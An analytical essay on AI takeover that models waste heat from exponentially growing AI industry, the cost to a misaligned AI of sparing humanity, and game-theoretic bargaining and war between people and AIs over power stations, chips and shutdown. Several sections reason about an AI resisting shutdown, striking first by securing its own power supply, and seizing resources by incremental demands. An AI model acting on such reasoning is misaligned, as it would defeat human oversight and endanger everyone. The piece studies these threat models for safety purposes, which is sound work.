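Between 1965 and 2020, output per unit of energy grew by about 1.2 per cent a year. If that continued, the economy could grow at that rate for ever without using more energy. There is also evidence that people have been able to switch away from scarce resources. This is reassuring about an economy of people, whose numbers may soon start to fall. It offers little reassurance about an economy in which machines double every year, because a 1.2 per cent annual improvement would make almost no difference to its energy use.

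Better chips could greatly reduce the heat produced by each computation. Today's servers probably use over 100,000 times the theoretical minimum energy, so an AI might double its computing 16 or 17 times without producing more heat. But it might not stop there. Zhu and Zhu point to the Jevons paradox, the tendency of people to use more of something when it becomes more efficient. An AI that always had a use for more computing would have good reason to run more of the better chips.

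Zhu and Zhu also hope that AI will reduce waste elsewhere, for example by finding better routes for cargo ships. The savings could help at first. But humanity uses only 20 terawatts in total, so eliminating all of that use would offset less than 2 per cent of the heat from a 1,200-terawatt industry.

Moving the computing into space would solve the heat problem more completely, but machines are hard to cool there, because in a vacuum heat can escape only as radiation. A gigawatt data centre would need more than a square kilometre of radiators at room temperature. Rockets also release heat during launch, and Zhu and Zhu argue that an orbiting data centre must run long enough to make up for it. That would take roughly two to six months if the equipment weighs 10 to 30 kilograms per kilowatt and the rocket is similar to SpaceX's Starship.

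Other fixes would protect people directly. Bacteria that feed on hydrogen can turn electricity into edible protein. If a fifth of the electricity ended up as food, solar farms about the size of Germany could supply the 800 gigawatts of food energy that everyone needs, although people need more than protein. A sunshade could cancel the first 1 per cent of waste heat, but Abbot and Malani note that with exponential growth, even blocking all sunlight would soon not be enough to offset the heat.

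All of these need someone who can force an unwilling operator to pay for them. While people own the data centres, governments can fine the owners or cut off the power. An AI that ran its own power stations and mines could ignore a fine, and a government would then need either enough force to shut it down or help from other AIs. Governments would also have to act together, because a country that limited its own industry would still be heated by other countries' industry and would face the competitive pressure Binder described to Moorhouse.

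Governments have controlled a global pollutant once, when they agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Every country eventually joined. The task was easier because few firms made those chemicals and substitutes were available. Waste heat is more like carbon dioxide, which nearly every industry produces and which governments have been much slower to control. Even the ozone treaty came 13 years after chemists first warned of the danger, and an industry that doubled every year would grow about eight-thousandfold in that time.

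## What would it cost an AI to leave humans enough to live on?

If nobody can force an AI to protect people, their survival depends on how much of its resources this would take and whether it cares enough to give them up. An AI that had just taken over Earth might have to set aside 40 per cent of its energy to give everyone a modest standard of living. For an AI that controlled the Sun, the same amount would be about one part in fifty trillion of its energy, but an AI that placed no value on people would not give up even that.

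### Plenty of room in space

Optimists often say that a powerful AI would leave Earth alone because space holds so much more. Earth has about 0.2 per cent of the mass of the planets, and the Sun has hundreds of times the mass of all the planets combined. About 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light falls on Earth. An AI could take almost everything in the Solar System without using the land that feeds people. Yudkowsky says this argument is common among effective accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible.

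The larger supply of resources elsewhere in the Solar System would be a strong reason for an AI to spare Earth if the AI could take only one, but it could take both. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares writes that an indifferent AI would consider only whether the living world contains more energy than it takes to collect. The supply elsewhere does not affect that comparison.

A better version of the objection weighs what an AI would gain by taking Earth against what it would have to spend. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that the United States could easily occupy Costa Rica but has no reason to, because it would gain less than the occupation would cost. Earth's resources might not be worth a fight either, which could protect people for as long as they can put up serious resistance. Resistance would not protect them from side effects, because an AI would have to spend extra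 resources to keep its waste heat from ruining a harvest.

### Seventy-seven dollars from a billionaire

Yudkowsky answers the optimists by comparing such an AI to Bernard Arnault, the head of the luxury-goods company LVMH, who had about $170 billion. Earth receives a fraction of the Sun's light equivalent to $77 of that fortune. Arnault would hardly notice losing $77, but that alone would not make him send it to a stranger. Similarly, an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would need a reason to leave a gap for Earth.

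Several readers thought Arnault was a bad example. One estimated that he has given about $100 million to charity, which is 0.06 per cent of his fortune and more than a million times the $77 in Yudkowsky's example. So anyone who predicted that Arnault would spare something for other people would have been right.

Yudkowsky makes the narrower claim that people are safe only if the AI happens to care about them, as Arnault gives money to causes he cares about. Arnault could make about two billion random $77 purchases before running out of money, and there are far more than two billion ways to spend $77.

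But an AI would have a closer connection to humanity than to a random cause. People would have built it and written much of the text it learned from, and they would already be living on Earth when it took over. Another reader imagined a much later AI replying that dozens of earlier generations of AI had also helped to create it, and that each could ask for a planet too.

### Why sparing Earth costs more than its sunlight

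Yudkowsky and Soares gave further replies in 2025 on the page *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that an AI would start out on Earth, where it could use the oceans to cool its computers and the ground to build space probes. If it held back from using them, it would reach the rest of the universe later.

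Leaving a gap in the collectors for sunlight to reach Earth would also take some effort. A collector closer to the Sun than Earth orbits faster than Earth does, so it would soon drift into the gap unless the AI kept steering it around. The collectors would also give off heat, which could overheat Earth unless the AI aimed it elsewhere.

The heat could be a serious problem. In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, Peters (2025) calculated what would happen to Earth if ordinary solar cells surrounded the Sun. The cells work well only if they are far enough from the Sun to stay cool, which puts Earth inside the sphere. According to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*, a complete sphere would warm Earth by 140°C. A partial sphere at about twice Earth's distance from the Sun could turn 4 per cent of the Sun's power into electricity while warming Earth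 by less than 3°C.

An AI that stopped at 4 per cent for people's sake would give up most of the power it could have had, not just the light that falls on Earth. It could probably keep people alive while giving up less, for example by shading Earth or moving them into a shelter.

The loss from delay depends on how fast galaxies move out of reach. Because space is expanding, a spacecraft that leaves later can reach fewer of them. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimates that something leaving now at the speed of light could still reach about 20 billion galaxies. About three drop out of reach each year. A year's delay therefore loses about one part in five billion of the reachable universe, and a month's delay one part in 60 billion, or a quarter of a galaxy.

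These proportions are nearly the same for spacecraft as slow as 2 per cent of the speed of light. They rest on the assumption that the expansion will keep accelerating, as the standard theory predicts, though Ord warns that the theory is not settled.

Ord, writing about human civilisation, saw little reason to hurry, since waiting a year would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by just one part in five billion. An AI might reason the same way if it saw any benefit in keeping people alive, such as learning from them. An AI that saw none would have no reason to give up even a quarter of a galaxy.

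### A large share early, almost nothing later

People now use nearly all the energy, metal and cement the world produces, but they could live on much less. At the population density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 people per square kilometre, all eight billion would fit on 4 per cent of the world's land, although the cropland that feeds them covers 11 per cent.

If an AI gave each person one kilowatt of power, roughly the average energy use per person in India, the total would be 8 terawatts. The table compares this with the power the AI might control at different stages. The last three amounts come from Ord.

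| What the AI controls | Total power | Share needed for 8 terawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Today's industry | 20 terawatts | 40 per cent |
| Industry after six doublings | 1,280 terawatts | 0.6 per cent |
| The Sun | 4 × 10²⁶ watts | 1 part in 50 trillion |
| The Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ watts | 1 part in 5 × 10²⁴ |
| The reachable universe | 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts | 1 part in 5 × 10³³ |

People need as much energy in the first row as in the last. The abundance argument applies to the later rows, but people would first have to survive the period covered by the early rows, when 8 terawatts is a lot for an AI to give up.

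Resources set aside early also slow the AI's growth. Suppose its industry doubles at a steady rate when it reinvests everything, and people's needs stay constant. If people receive a share *f* of the output at the start, then

delay = doubling time × log₂(1 / (1 − f))

If people receive half, for example, the AI starts with half as much to invest and needs one extra doubling to catch up. It falls no further behind after that, because people's needs do not grow. The next table combines this formula with Ord's figure of one part in five billion per year.

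| Share for people at the start | Delay if industry doubles every year | Delay if it doubles every month | Loss with yearly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | 9 months | 3 weeks | 1 part in 7 billion |
| 80 per cent | 2.3 years | 10 weeks | 1 part in 2 billion |
| 99 per cent | 6.6 years | 7 months | 1 part in 750 million |

The 80 per cent row is close to Binder's figure for what people consume now. So if an AI let everyone keep consuming as much as they do today, it would lose less than a billionth of the reachable universe.

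The formula leaves out the limit on how much heat Earth can take. To keep the planet habitable, an AI would have to stop expanding its industry on Earth at or well before about 1,200 terawatts, and expand only in space after that. The delay would be longer if it was not ready to expand into space by then.

### How much concern would be enough?

In a comment on Soares's post, Paul Christiano argued that sparing humans would take so little of an AI's resources that even a slight preference would decide whether they live. He guessed that an AI could gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone. At Ord's rate, a billionth corresponds to a delay of five years and a trillionth to about two days. Christiano thought keeping Earth livable would delay an AI by closer to a month than a year.

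A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend more than that on things they hardly care about. Christiano thought most societies would pay far more to protect the environment, help aliens, or show respect to gods they were fairly sure did not exist. He expected an AI's preferences to be messy too, and knew of no good reason to be confident that none would concern the civilisation that built it.

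Carl Shulman, another researcher, agreed with nearly all of this. He added that an AI could stop people causing trouble without killing them, by assigning several superintelligent guards to each person, and that the guards would use few resources compared with keeping the person alive.

Soares replied that his post was only about an AI that does not care at all, and that he had not thought much about the alternatives. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something similar to humans. But he thought getting an AI to care even slightly about people themselves is almost as hard as getting it to fully share human goals.

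Christiano and Soares therefore agree about an AI that has no concern for people and nothing else to gain from them, but Christiano thinks such an AI is less likely. He put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent, and thought most of the danger came from causes other than a lack of concern for people. AIs might fight each other, kill people to secure a takeover, or have a goal that conflicts with human survival, such as turning Earth into a giant data centre.

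### When slight concern would fail

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research assumes that misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power. If they have no reason to keep people alive, he expects everyone to die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But he thinks that sparing people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. His estimate is shorter than most of the table's delays for yearly doubling, so it requires either very fast growth or survivors who live frugally.

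Greenblatt describes three situations in which an AI that cared slightly about people might let them die anyway. In one, the AI is impatient. An AI that valued next year's resources at nine tenths of this year's would see a month's delay as a loss of nearly 1 per cent, about 500 million times the share of galaxies lost to the delay. Even if it discounted the future by a thousandth of one per cent a year, it would lose almost one part in a million by waiting a month. Greenblatt notes that impatient AIs would have less to gain from a slow takeover and would be more willing to make deals with people.

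An AI competing with another AI could lose ground by waiting to protect people. Suppose the two own equal industries that double every month, and one pauses its growth for a month. The other's industry becomes twice as large, so the share of the AI that waited falls from a half to a third. If the industries doubled every year instead, it would still have nearly 49 per cent after a month's pause. Neither would lose ground if both paused, but they might not trust each other to keep such an agreement.

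Christiano thought a conflict like this was the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Soares expected one AI to gain a decisive lead quickly, which would leave little time for a race.

A third possibility is that the AI might never get round to leaving humans enough to live on. People and organisations are bad at acting on very small priorities unrelated to their other work. Someone may sincerely want to save a box of old letters and still throw it out when clearing a house. Greenblatt thinks this is possible but unlikely for an AI, which might be better at keeping track of many small aims while it rebuilds the world.

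Slight concern for humans could also fail to protect them if it did not grow with the AI's wealth. A reader of Greenblatt's notes imagined an AI that loses one point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it can use. Killing eight billion people would be as bad for it as losing eight million stars. The reader expected this AI to slow its expansion to save them, but Ord calculates that thousands of stars move out of reach every second. Within a few hours, the AI would lose more points from the delay than from killing everyone. Christiano's argument works best if an AI would give up a fixed fraction of everything it could ever have.

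### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt concludes that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of all people would die in expectation, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25 per cent. The first figure is an average over the possible outcomes, so the actual share of people who die could be higher or lower.

He begins with an 85 per cent chance that the AIs would have at least slight motivation to keep people alive, and a 20 per cent chance that this motivation would not be enough. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives about a 70 per cent chance that people are safe from industrial expansion. He raises this to about 75 per cent, because the AIs might care much more than slightly or might not want to expand quickly. That leaves a 25 per cent chance that expansion kills a large fraction of people, and in most of those cases it kills everyone.

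| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other deaths he expects |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15 per cent | A further 10 per cent chance that a large fraction of people die |
| AIs that actively want to kill or remake people | 4 per cent | A further 4 per cent chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5 per cent | About a quarter of people on average, if expansion has not killed everyone |

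Industrial expansion therefore accounts for 15 of the 25 percentage points of extinction risk. The takeover itself could kill almost nobody or most people. Weaker AIs would probably kill more, because they would find it harder to stay in control while people were alive.

These numbers are judgements, and Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. The 85 per cent matters most. The reader who imagined the point-scoring AI accepted the argument's outline but put the chance of any such motivation at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. If that figure replaces the 85 per cent and Greenblatt's other steps stay the same, the chance of mass death from expansion rises from 25 per cent to about 90 per cent.

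Such estimates can also change without new evidence. Under Soares's post, one commenter gave a 50 per cent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people, lowered it to about a third after more thought, and later suggested 20 per cent.

Greenblatt does not think the exact chance of extinction should change what anyone does about AI, because people would lose control of the future either way. Shulman objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who ends up with distant galaxies. For them, a 25 per cent chance of extinction is very different from near certainty.

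### Where slight concern might come from

Training is one possible source of concern for humans in an AI. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of concern for people and other creatures. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that this could leave an AI with about as much regard for humanity as people would have for an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Few people would want to let the octopuses die out if saving them took almost no resources.

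Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would acquire concern for people this way. They argue in *Won’t AI want to keep us happy and healthy* that the human wish to conserve nature is an accident of how people developed, which an AI need not share. They also warn in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?* that an AI that acts nicely 95 per cent of the time is not necessarily 95 per cent nice, because it may have quite different goals that happen to produce nice behaviour in the situations its makers have tested.

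An AI that did not care about people might still keep them alive because somebody else cared. Greenblatt suggests that it could meet aliens who would give it something in return for keeping humans alive. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay thought the AI might spare people to show other AIs that it does not betray those who have helped it. Some researchers take seriously acausal trade, in which two parties that cannot communicate each do what the other would want, because each predicts that the other will do the same.

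Soares thinks it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but he doesn't find this reassuring. Nobody knows whether such aliens exist or would want humans in particular. The reader who gave the lower estimate attributed most of it to aliens and only about 1 per cent to the AI acquiring concern for humans in training.

### What kind of survival?

An AI could keep people alive in ways they would hate. Greenblatt ranks three options by how much of the AI's resources they would use. Preserving Earth would use the most, though he thinks it would probably still take less than a billionth. Keeping people alive in a shelter while industry boiled the oceans would use less. Scanning everyone's brain and running the copies as software would use the least, and might take a trillionth or less. An AI that cared only slightly about people would have reason to choose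 whichever option used the least and still satisfied that concern. Greenblatt counts scanning people as killing them unless they consent or would accept it on reflection.

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay argued that an AI could care about humans a little and still not spend enough to keep them alive. Air and a mild climate are free while Earth is intact. If industry took the planet apart, someone would have to manufacture both, and an AI willing to spend a dollar on each person might not cover the cost.

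Yudkowsky and Soares think that even an AI with ample resources would probably get the details wrong. If it acquired a preference for "free people getting what they want" as one among millions, it might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold people forever to the values of the 2020s, or decide that all animals count equally and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. They offer these as illustrations, not predictions.

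They also expect an AI's preferences to interfere with one another. People who love nature might still change it if they could, for example by sparing caterpillars from the wasp larvae that eat them alive. An AI that was fond of humans might want to improve them too. Soares expects the result to resemble humanity but no longer be human.

One commenter on his post suggested a simpler kind of concern that avoids some of these problems. An AI might respect the boundaries of any intelligent creatures it found, as a considerate person does with strangers. It would only have to leave people alone, not understand what they want or make them happy. But people left alone on Earth would still need its farmland, climate and sunlight, so the AI would have to take the one of Greenblatt's three options that uses the most resources.

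## How could open conflict over energy, land or chips begin?

Open conflict is most likely to begin when one side expects to become much weaker soon and cannot trust the other to leave it alone afterwards. Competition over power stations, chips and land increases this danger, because whoever gains them can use them to gain more. If the balance of power shifted slowly, though, people might lose nearly everything without a war, because no single loss would be worth fighting over.

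### Why war needs an explanation

War destroys part of the prize, so both sides could usually do better by sharing it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon illustrates this with $100. Two sides can agree on how to divide the money, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each side on average, because an even chance at $100 is worth $50 and fighting costs $20. Any split that gives each side more than $30 is therefore better for both than war.

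In general, suppose the first side wins with probability *p*, and war costs the two sides c₁ and c₂, measured as shares of the prize. Both prefer peace if the first side's share is between

p − c₁ and p + c₂

This range exists even when one side is much stronger. With an 80 per cent chance of winning, fighting for the $100 would be worth $60 to the stronger side and nothing to the weaker one, so the weaker side could keep up to $40 in a deal. An AI that grew stronger than people would therefore have reason to demand more electricity, but its strength alone would not give it a reason to fight.

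The argument assumes the sides can divide the prize and do not enjoy gambling with their survival. Fearon thinks people can find a way to divide most things. Mafia bosses, for example, have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to share out construction contracts.

He sees two main reasons why rational opponents fight anyway. They may disagree about who would win, and each may have a reason to mislead the other. Or they may face a *commitment problem*, in which a deal would suit both sides but one of them would have reason to break it later.

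Disagreement about who would win can eliminate every deal that both sides would accept. If each side thought it had an 80 per cent chance of winning the $100, each would expect $60 from fighting, and no split gives both of them that much. Talking may not resolve the disagreement. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, many Russians had a low opinion of Japan's army. Japan's leaders could not correct this by saying their forces were good, because the Russians had no reason to believe them, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have made winning harder.

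### What people and AIs might not know about each other

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this theory to AIs that have goals that conflict with human ones, can plan around what others will do, and are roughly as powerful as humanity. A vastly stronger AI would have almost no need to bargain with humans.

Goldstein expects people and AIs to disagree about who would win a war more often than countries do. No army has fought an AI, and a general cannot judge an AI's chance of winning from its score on a multiple-choice test. Weapons may also affect the two sides differently, since a biological weapon that could kill everyone in a city might not damage a data centre. People might also be overconfident because they find it hard to think of software as an opponent.

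He also worries about how far a war would spread once it began. The table gives his illustrative payoffs for each side, depending on whether each fights with restraint.

| | Opponent fights a limited war | Opponent fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Fight a limited war | 0.4 | 0 |
| Fight a total war | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Both sides do best if both hold back. But with these numbers, a side should hold back only if it thinks its opponent will more likely than not do the same. Countries have often relied on conventions for that confidence. The strategist Thomas Schelling called these conventions focal points, and they include stopping at a river or a coastline, or using no nuclear weapons. They tend to work when each side has something similar to lose, such as cities they want to protect.

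Goldstein thinks AIs might have no civilians, cities or territory to protect. One remedy he considers, borrowed from the physicist Leo Szilard, is to publish in advance a list that matches each city with the group of computers an AI would lose for attacking it.

An AI that wanted physical inputs would have more to lose than he suggests. Its power stations, mines and factories would be at known places, and both sides could agree to spare them. But the two sides' targets overlap. Many data centres are in or near cities and share a grid with hospitals and waterworks, so an attack on the AI's power supply would be hard to distinguish from an attack on people.

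### When one side is growing

Even two sides that agree about who would win may fight if the balance of power is about to change. People might accept a fair division of electricity today but expect the AI to demand much more once it is stronger. Even if the AI sincerely promised restraint, it would have reason to break the promise later, and people would know this.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calculates how large the change must be. Suppose war would permanently destroy a share *d* of all output, and the rising side's chance of winning is about to increase by Δ. If both sides are very patient, the declining side does better to fight now when

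Δ × (1 − d) > d

If war would destroy a fifth of output, the rising side's chance of winning must increase by more than 25 percentage points for war to begin. If war would destroy half of output or more, no increase is large enough. These thresholds assume that the declining side makes all the offers. A smaller increase would be enough if the rising side could set the terms.

The speed of growth therefore matters. Suppose an AI has 25 per cent of all industry and its chance of winning a conflict equals its share. If its industry doubles in a year while everyone else's stays the same, its share rises to 40 per cent. If it doubles every three months instead, its share reaches 84 per cent by the end of the year. Governments that needed a year to negotiate each new agreement might keep up with the slower growth but would have little hope of keeping up with the faster growth.

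Goldstein expects fast changes because AIs sometimes gain abilities in sudden steps and may help improve other AIs. He suggests limiting how quickly AI capabilities grow.

A growing AI might accept such a limit to avoid a war. Fearon notes that a rising state can have reason to give away some sources of its new strength, and that European states which gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. An AI could hand over power stations or leave its chips in buildings that people control. People could check its compliance fairly easily, because large sites are hard to hide. But an AI with better algorithms could keep to a limit on chips and still grow much more capable.

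### A power station that changes the odds

In these examples, the AI grows no matter what the two sides agree to. But when they bargain over energy, land or chips, the agreement itself can make one side stronger.

Suppose a region's power stations produce 100 units of electricity in each of two rounds of bargaining. People control 80 units and an AI controls 20. The AI demands one of the people's power stations, which produces 20 units. If the two sides fight in the first round, the AI has a 40 per cent chance of winning. The winner takes all the electricity in both rounds, but the war destroys a fifth of it. If people hand over the station, the AI can demand more in the second round, and it will leave them just enough electricity to keep them from fighting.

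| What happens | People's total | The AI's total |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 160 | 40 |
| War in the first round | 96 | 64 |
| People hand over the station and the AI asks for nothing more | 120 | 80 |
| People hand over the station and the AI's chance of winning rises to 50 per cent | 100 | 100 |
| People hand over the station and the AI's chance of winning rises to 80 per cent | 76 | 124 |

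The AI would rather fight than leave things as they are, since war is worth 64 units to it and the present division is worth 40. If the AI would stop after getting the station, both sides would prefer a handover to war. But the station would power more chips and factories, which would improve the AI's chances in the second round. If its chance of winning rose to 50 per cent, people would still do slightly better by giving way. Above 55 per cent, they would do better to fight in the first round, while they were still the stronger side.

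The AI could try to keep the peace by giving people all the electricity in the first round. They would then end up with at least 116 units even if the AI's chance of winning rose to 80 per cent, so they would have no reason to fight. This works because the first round accounts for half of everything at stake. If the second round lasted nine times as long as the first, war would be worth 480 units to people, while they would get only 244 in total by keeping the peace, even with all of the first round's electricity.

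### Losing a little at a time

A state can also lose territory without a war. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, considers two states that bargain repeatedly over territory, where the state that holds more has a better chance of winning the next war. He proves that they never fight if they can divide the territory as finely as they like, a small transfer changes the odds only slightly, and neither side likes gambling. Instead, one of them may lose its territory in slices, each too small to be worth a war.

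Suppose that an AI makes all the demands, people can only accept or fight, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the power stations. In each round the AI then takes a further share of

c × (1 − δ)²

Here *c* is what people would lose in a war, measured in rounds of total output, and δ is the sides' patience, as in Thompson's model of the zinc tax. If δ is 0.9 and *c* is 1, the AI takes 1 per cent of the stations each round. Starting from half, it has all of them after about 50 rounds. If the stations gave it no advantage in war, it would take 10 per cent once and then stop. People resist more when losing stations would weaken them in a war, so the AI takes less at a time but keeps making demands.

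The outcome also depends on how strongly resources affect the odds. If the AI's chance of winning rose by only half a percentage point for each extra percentage point of its share, its share would level off at 70 per cent under the same formula of demand and concession. If its chance rose by more than one point for each extra point, a side that started well ahead would eventually take everything, or nearly everything. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth for an AI with its own factories.

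### When one loss decides everything

Fearon's peaceful result can fail when a small concession greatly improves the other side's odds of winning a war. His earlier paper gives a possible example from 1939, when the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands from Finland. Stalin seems to have thought he needed them to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they did not trust him to stop there, and the two countries went to war.

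An AI might gain a decisive advantage from the first site that had its own fuel, power station and repair robots, because people could no longer switch it off from outside. Controlling one of the few factories that make the most advanced chips might also be decisive. One more solar farm would hardly matter to an AI that already had a thousand.

Powell questions how small a jump in one side's odds of winning can cause a war. In Fearon's model, a jump of any size can do so if the sides are patient enough, partly because the one-off losses from a war become trivial compared with an endless future. Powell assumes instead that war destroys a fraction d of all future output. Any jump can still cause a war if the rising side makes all the demands. But if the declining side makes the offers, it has something to lose by fighting because it can set the terms, so the jump must be at least d/(1 − d),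 or 25 percentage points when war destroys a fifth of output.

If the two sides can trade resources only in large pieces, the risk of conflict may be greatest when one is moderately stronger than the other. Fearon finds that patient states then tend to stay at peace when they are roughly equal in strength or when one is overwhelmingly stronger. In between, the dissatisfied side is strong enough to demand a change, but the other would rather fight than give up a whole piece. An AI growing from almost nothing to dominance could pass through two such periods, one before it equalled humanity in strength and one after.

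People could reduce this danger by sharing a power station's output while keeping the station. If they sold an AI 300 megawatts from a plant they still operated, the AI could do more computing, but people could still cut off its power. That would make a sudden change in the odds less likely, though an AI that used the computing to design weapons would still become stronger.

An AI could also use money to gain strength, but usually more slowly, unless plenty of chips were available to rent. While it looked for sellers or built a data centre, people could freeze its account or refuse to sell to it. Paying it a billion dollars would therefore be less likely to leave people permanently weaker at once than handing over a power station.

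### The cost of standing guard

Two sides might also fight because keeping the peace is too expensive. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. He thought the country might then have to consider starting a war at the best moment.

In Powell's model, at least one of two very patient sides prefers war if war would destroy a smaller share of output than the two sides together spend on defence. If people spent 12 per cent of all output guarding against an AI, and the AI spent another 12 per cent guarding against people, at least one of them would prefer a war that destroyed 20 per cent of output. The winner could stop spending on defence and use the savings to build more factories. An AI that wanted as much computing as possible would have less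 of it for every gigawatt it used for defence.

### Cutting the power

The most obvious trigger is an attempt to switch an AI off. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein point out that under current law an AI is its maker's property. If a company finds that its AI has the wrong goals, it has good reason to shut it down or retrain it, and the police and courts would support the company. An AI that wanted to keep pursuing its goals would have reason to stop all of them.

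In one game-theoretic model of this conflict, people and an AI can each attack the other or leave it alone. Shutting the AI down counts as an attack by people.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| The AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| The AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

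Salib and Goldstein chose the numbers to illustrate the problem, and the result depends on how each side ranks the outcomes. If peace were worth 6,000 to each side, neither would attack an opponent it expected to be peaceful. Salib and Goldstein also leave out talks, warnings and small retaliations. But the game does not require the AI to hate anyone or to want more than it has.

An AI might not wait for people to act. A sudden power cut would stop it, so each side could have a large advantage if it moved first. Suppose people had an 80 per cent chance of winning if they cut the power without warning, but only a 45 per cent chance if the AI had already secured its own supply, which would leave the AI a 55 per cent chance. If war destroyed a fifth of the disputed resources, people could expect 64 per cent of the original total from striking first, and the AI could expect 44 per cent. These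 shares add up to more than 100 per cent, so no peaceful division could give both sides as much as they would expect from striking first.

Fearon doubts that an advantage in striking first often causes a war by itself. Europe's leaders in 1914 believed strongly in the advantages of attack, yet they had been at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks it more likely that such advantages leave less room for agreement, which makes other disputes more dangerous. For example, a grid operator might cut power to a data centre during a heatwave to keep hospitals running, and an AI with little time to decide might treat the cut as the start of an attack.

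An off switch is safest if it works equally well whoever acts first. An AI that could escape the switch by moving quickly would have a reason to hurry, but it would gain nothing from surprise if people could still cut the power after it attacked. It could be hard to persuade the AI to accept such a switch because, as Goldstein notes, an agreement about an off switch is also an agreement about who will be more powerful. People would do better to install it before the AI was strong enough to refuse.

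### Rival AIs and human resistance

A war could also begin between AIs. If two were growing quickly, the one that secured the next group of power stations might soon be far ahead, which would give the other a reason to attack early. Human history offers some support for this. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Germany's leaders, for instance, accepted a serious risk of war in 1914 partly because they feared Russia was becoming too strong.

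People could suffer in such a war even if neither side targeted them, because they would depend on many of the same power lines, ports and factories as the AIs. They might also have to choose a side, since a government that supplied electricity to one AI would be helping it against the other. An AI that was indifferent to people might then attack them for supplying its rival.

People might start a conflict to stop industry from ruining their habitat. So far they have mostly used lawful means, such as the local votes against data centres in November 2026. One reader of Greenblatt's notes thinks people would fight desperately if an AI's industry threatened to boil the oceans. Either they would defeat the AI early or it would exterminate them to end the threat they posed, so he thinks an AI would probably kill very few people or almost everyone.

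This reader puts the chance of extinction, or of an AI keeping only a tiny remnant of humanity alive, at 29 per cent. He sees another 8 per cent chance that a superintelligence kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people. If an AI takes over, he expects about 89 per cent of people to die on average, while Greenblatt estimates about half. He compares this to a country at war, where the army may protect most civilians, but if the army collapses, the enemy can massacre them.

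The argument is right that resistance could give an indifferent AI a reason to kill people, but it is less clear that people would resist in time. Waste heat and the loss of farmland would build up gradually at first, and people might accept each new solar farm just as they accept losing small slices of territory in Fearon's account. By the time everyone agreed that the danger was intolerable, the AI might be too strong for them to threaten. It would then have little need to kill them for security, particularly if Shulman is right that it could guard every survivor using few resources.

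The same reader doubts that a rogue AI would calculate so carefully. He thinks that when today's AIs defy people, they have usually slipped into a confused or malicious role. The bargaining model would not cover a war that began this way, because it assumes that both sides understand their own interests. Better terms would do little to prevent such a war, though an off switch could still help.

### Would rights for AIs help to keep the peace?

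Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which companies already have. They argue that threats of punishment would not be enough, because an AI that expects people to switch it off anyway has little more to lose by breaking the law.

Forbidding people to switch AIs off would not reliably solve the problem either. In the game above, an AI that people attack gets nothing if it does not fight back and 1,000 if it does. Suppose a law limited what people could do to the AI, raising its payoff for not fighting back to 1,500 and lowering theirs from 5,000 to 3,500. The AI would then do better to obey, and people would still get more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. But if attacking an AI that does not fight back had been worth only 3,999 to people before the law, no such law would work. People would have to give up more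 than 1,000 to make obeying better for the AI than fighting back, which would leave them with less than 3,000.

People might also repeal the law protecting the AI once they felt safe, because they give something up to protect it. Trade is different because both sides gain from it. People could give an AI computing time, for example, in return for a cure for a disease. A contract that forbade the two sides to destroy each other would be useless, since the injured side might not survive to sue. But a court could enforce thousands of small contracts, and each side would lose the future benefits of trade if it destroyed the other.

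In the original game, an AI gains 2,000 by attacking people who leave it alone. If trade with them were worth 300 a year to the AI, seven years of trade would be worth more than the attack. If trade were worth only 10 a year, exceeding the gain from attacking would take over two centuries. The proposal therefore works best while people can do something that the AI would need a lot of resources to do itself. Salib and Goldstein expect that period to last longer than many others do, but they accept that an extremely powerful AI might need nothing from people.

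People would still have land, ore and power stations to sell, even if their work had become worthless. But an AI that could run these things itself might prefer to seize them rather than buy them, as with the ore in Thompson's example. Contract rights would protect owners most if seizure were likely to damage the property, or if other AIs would punish the thief.

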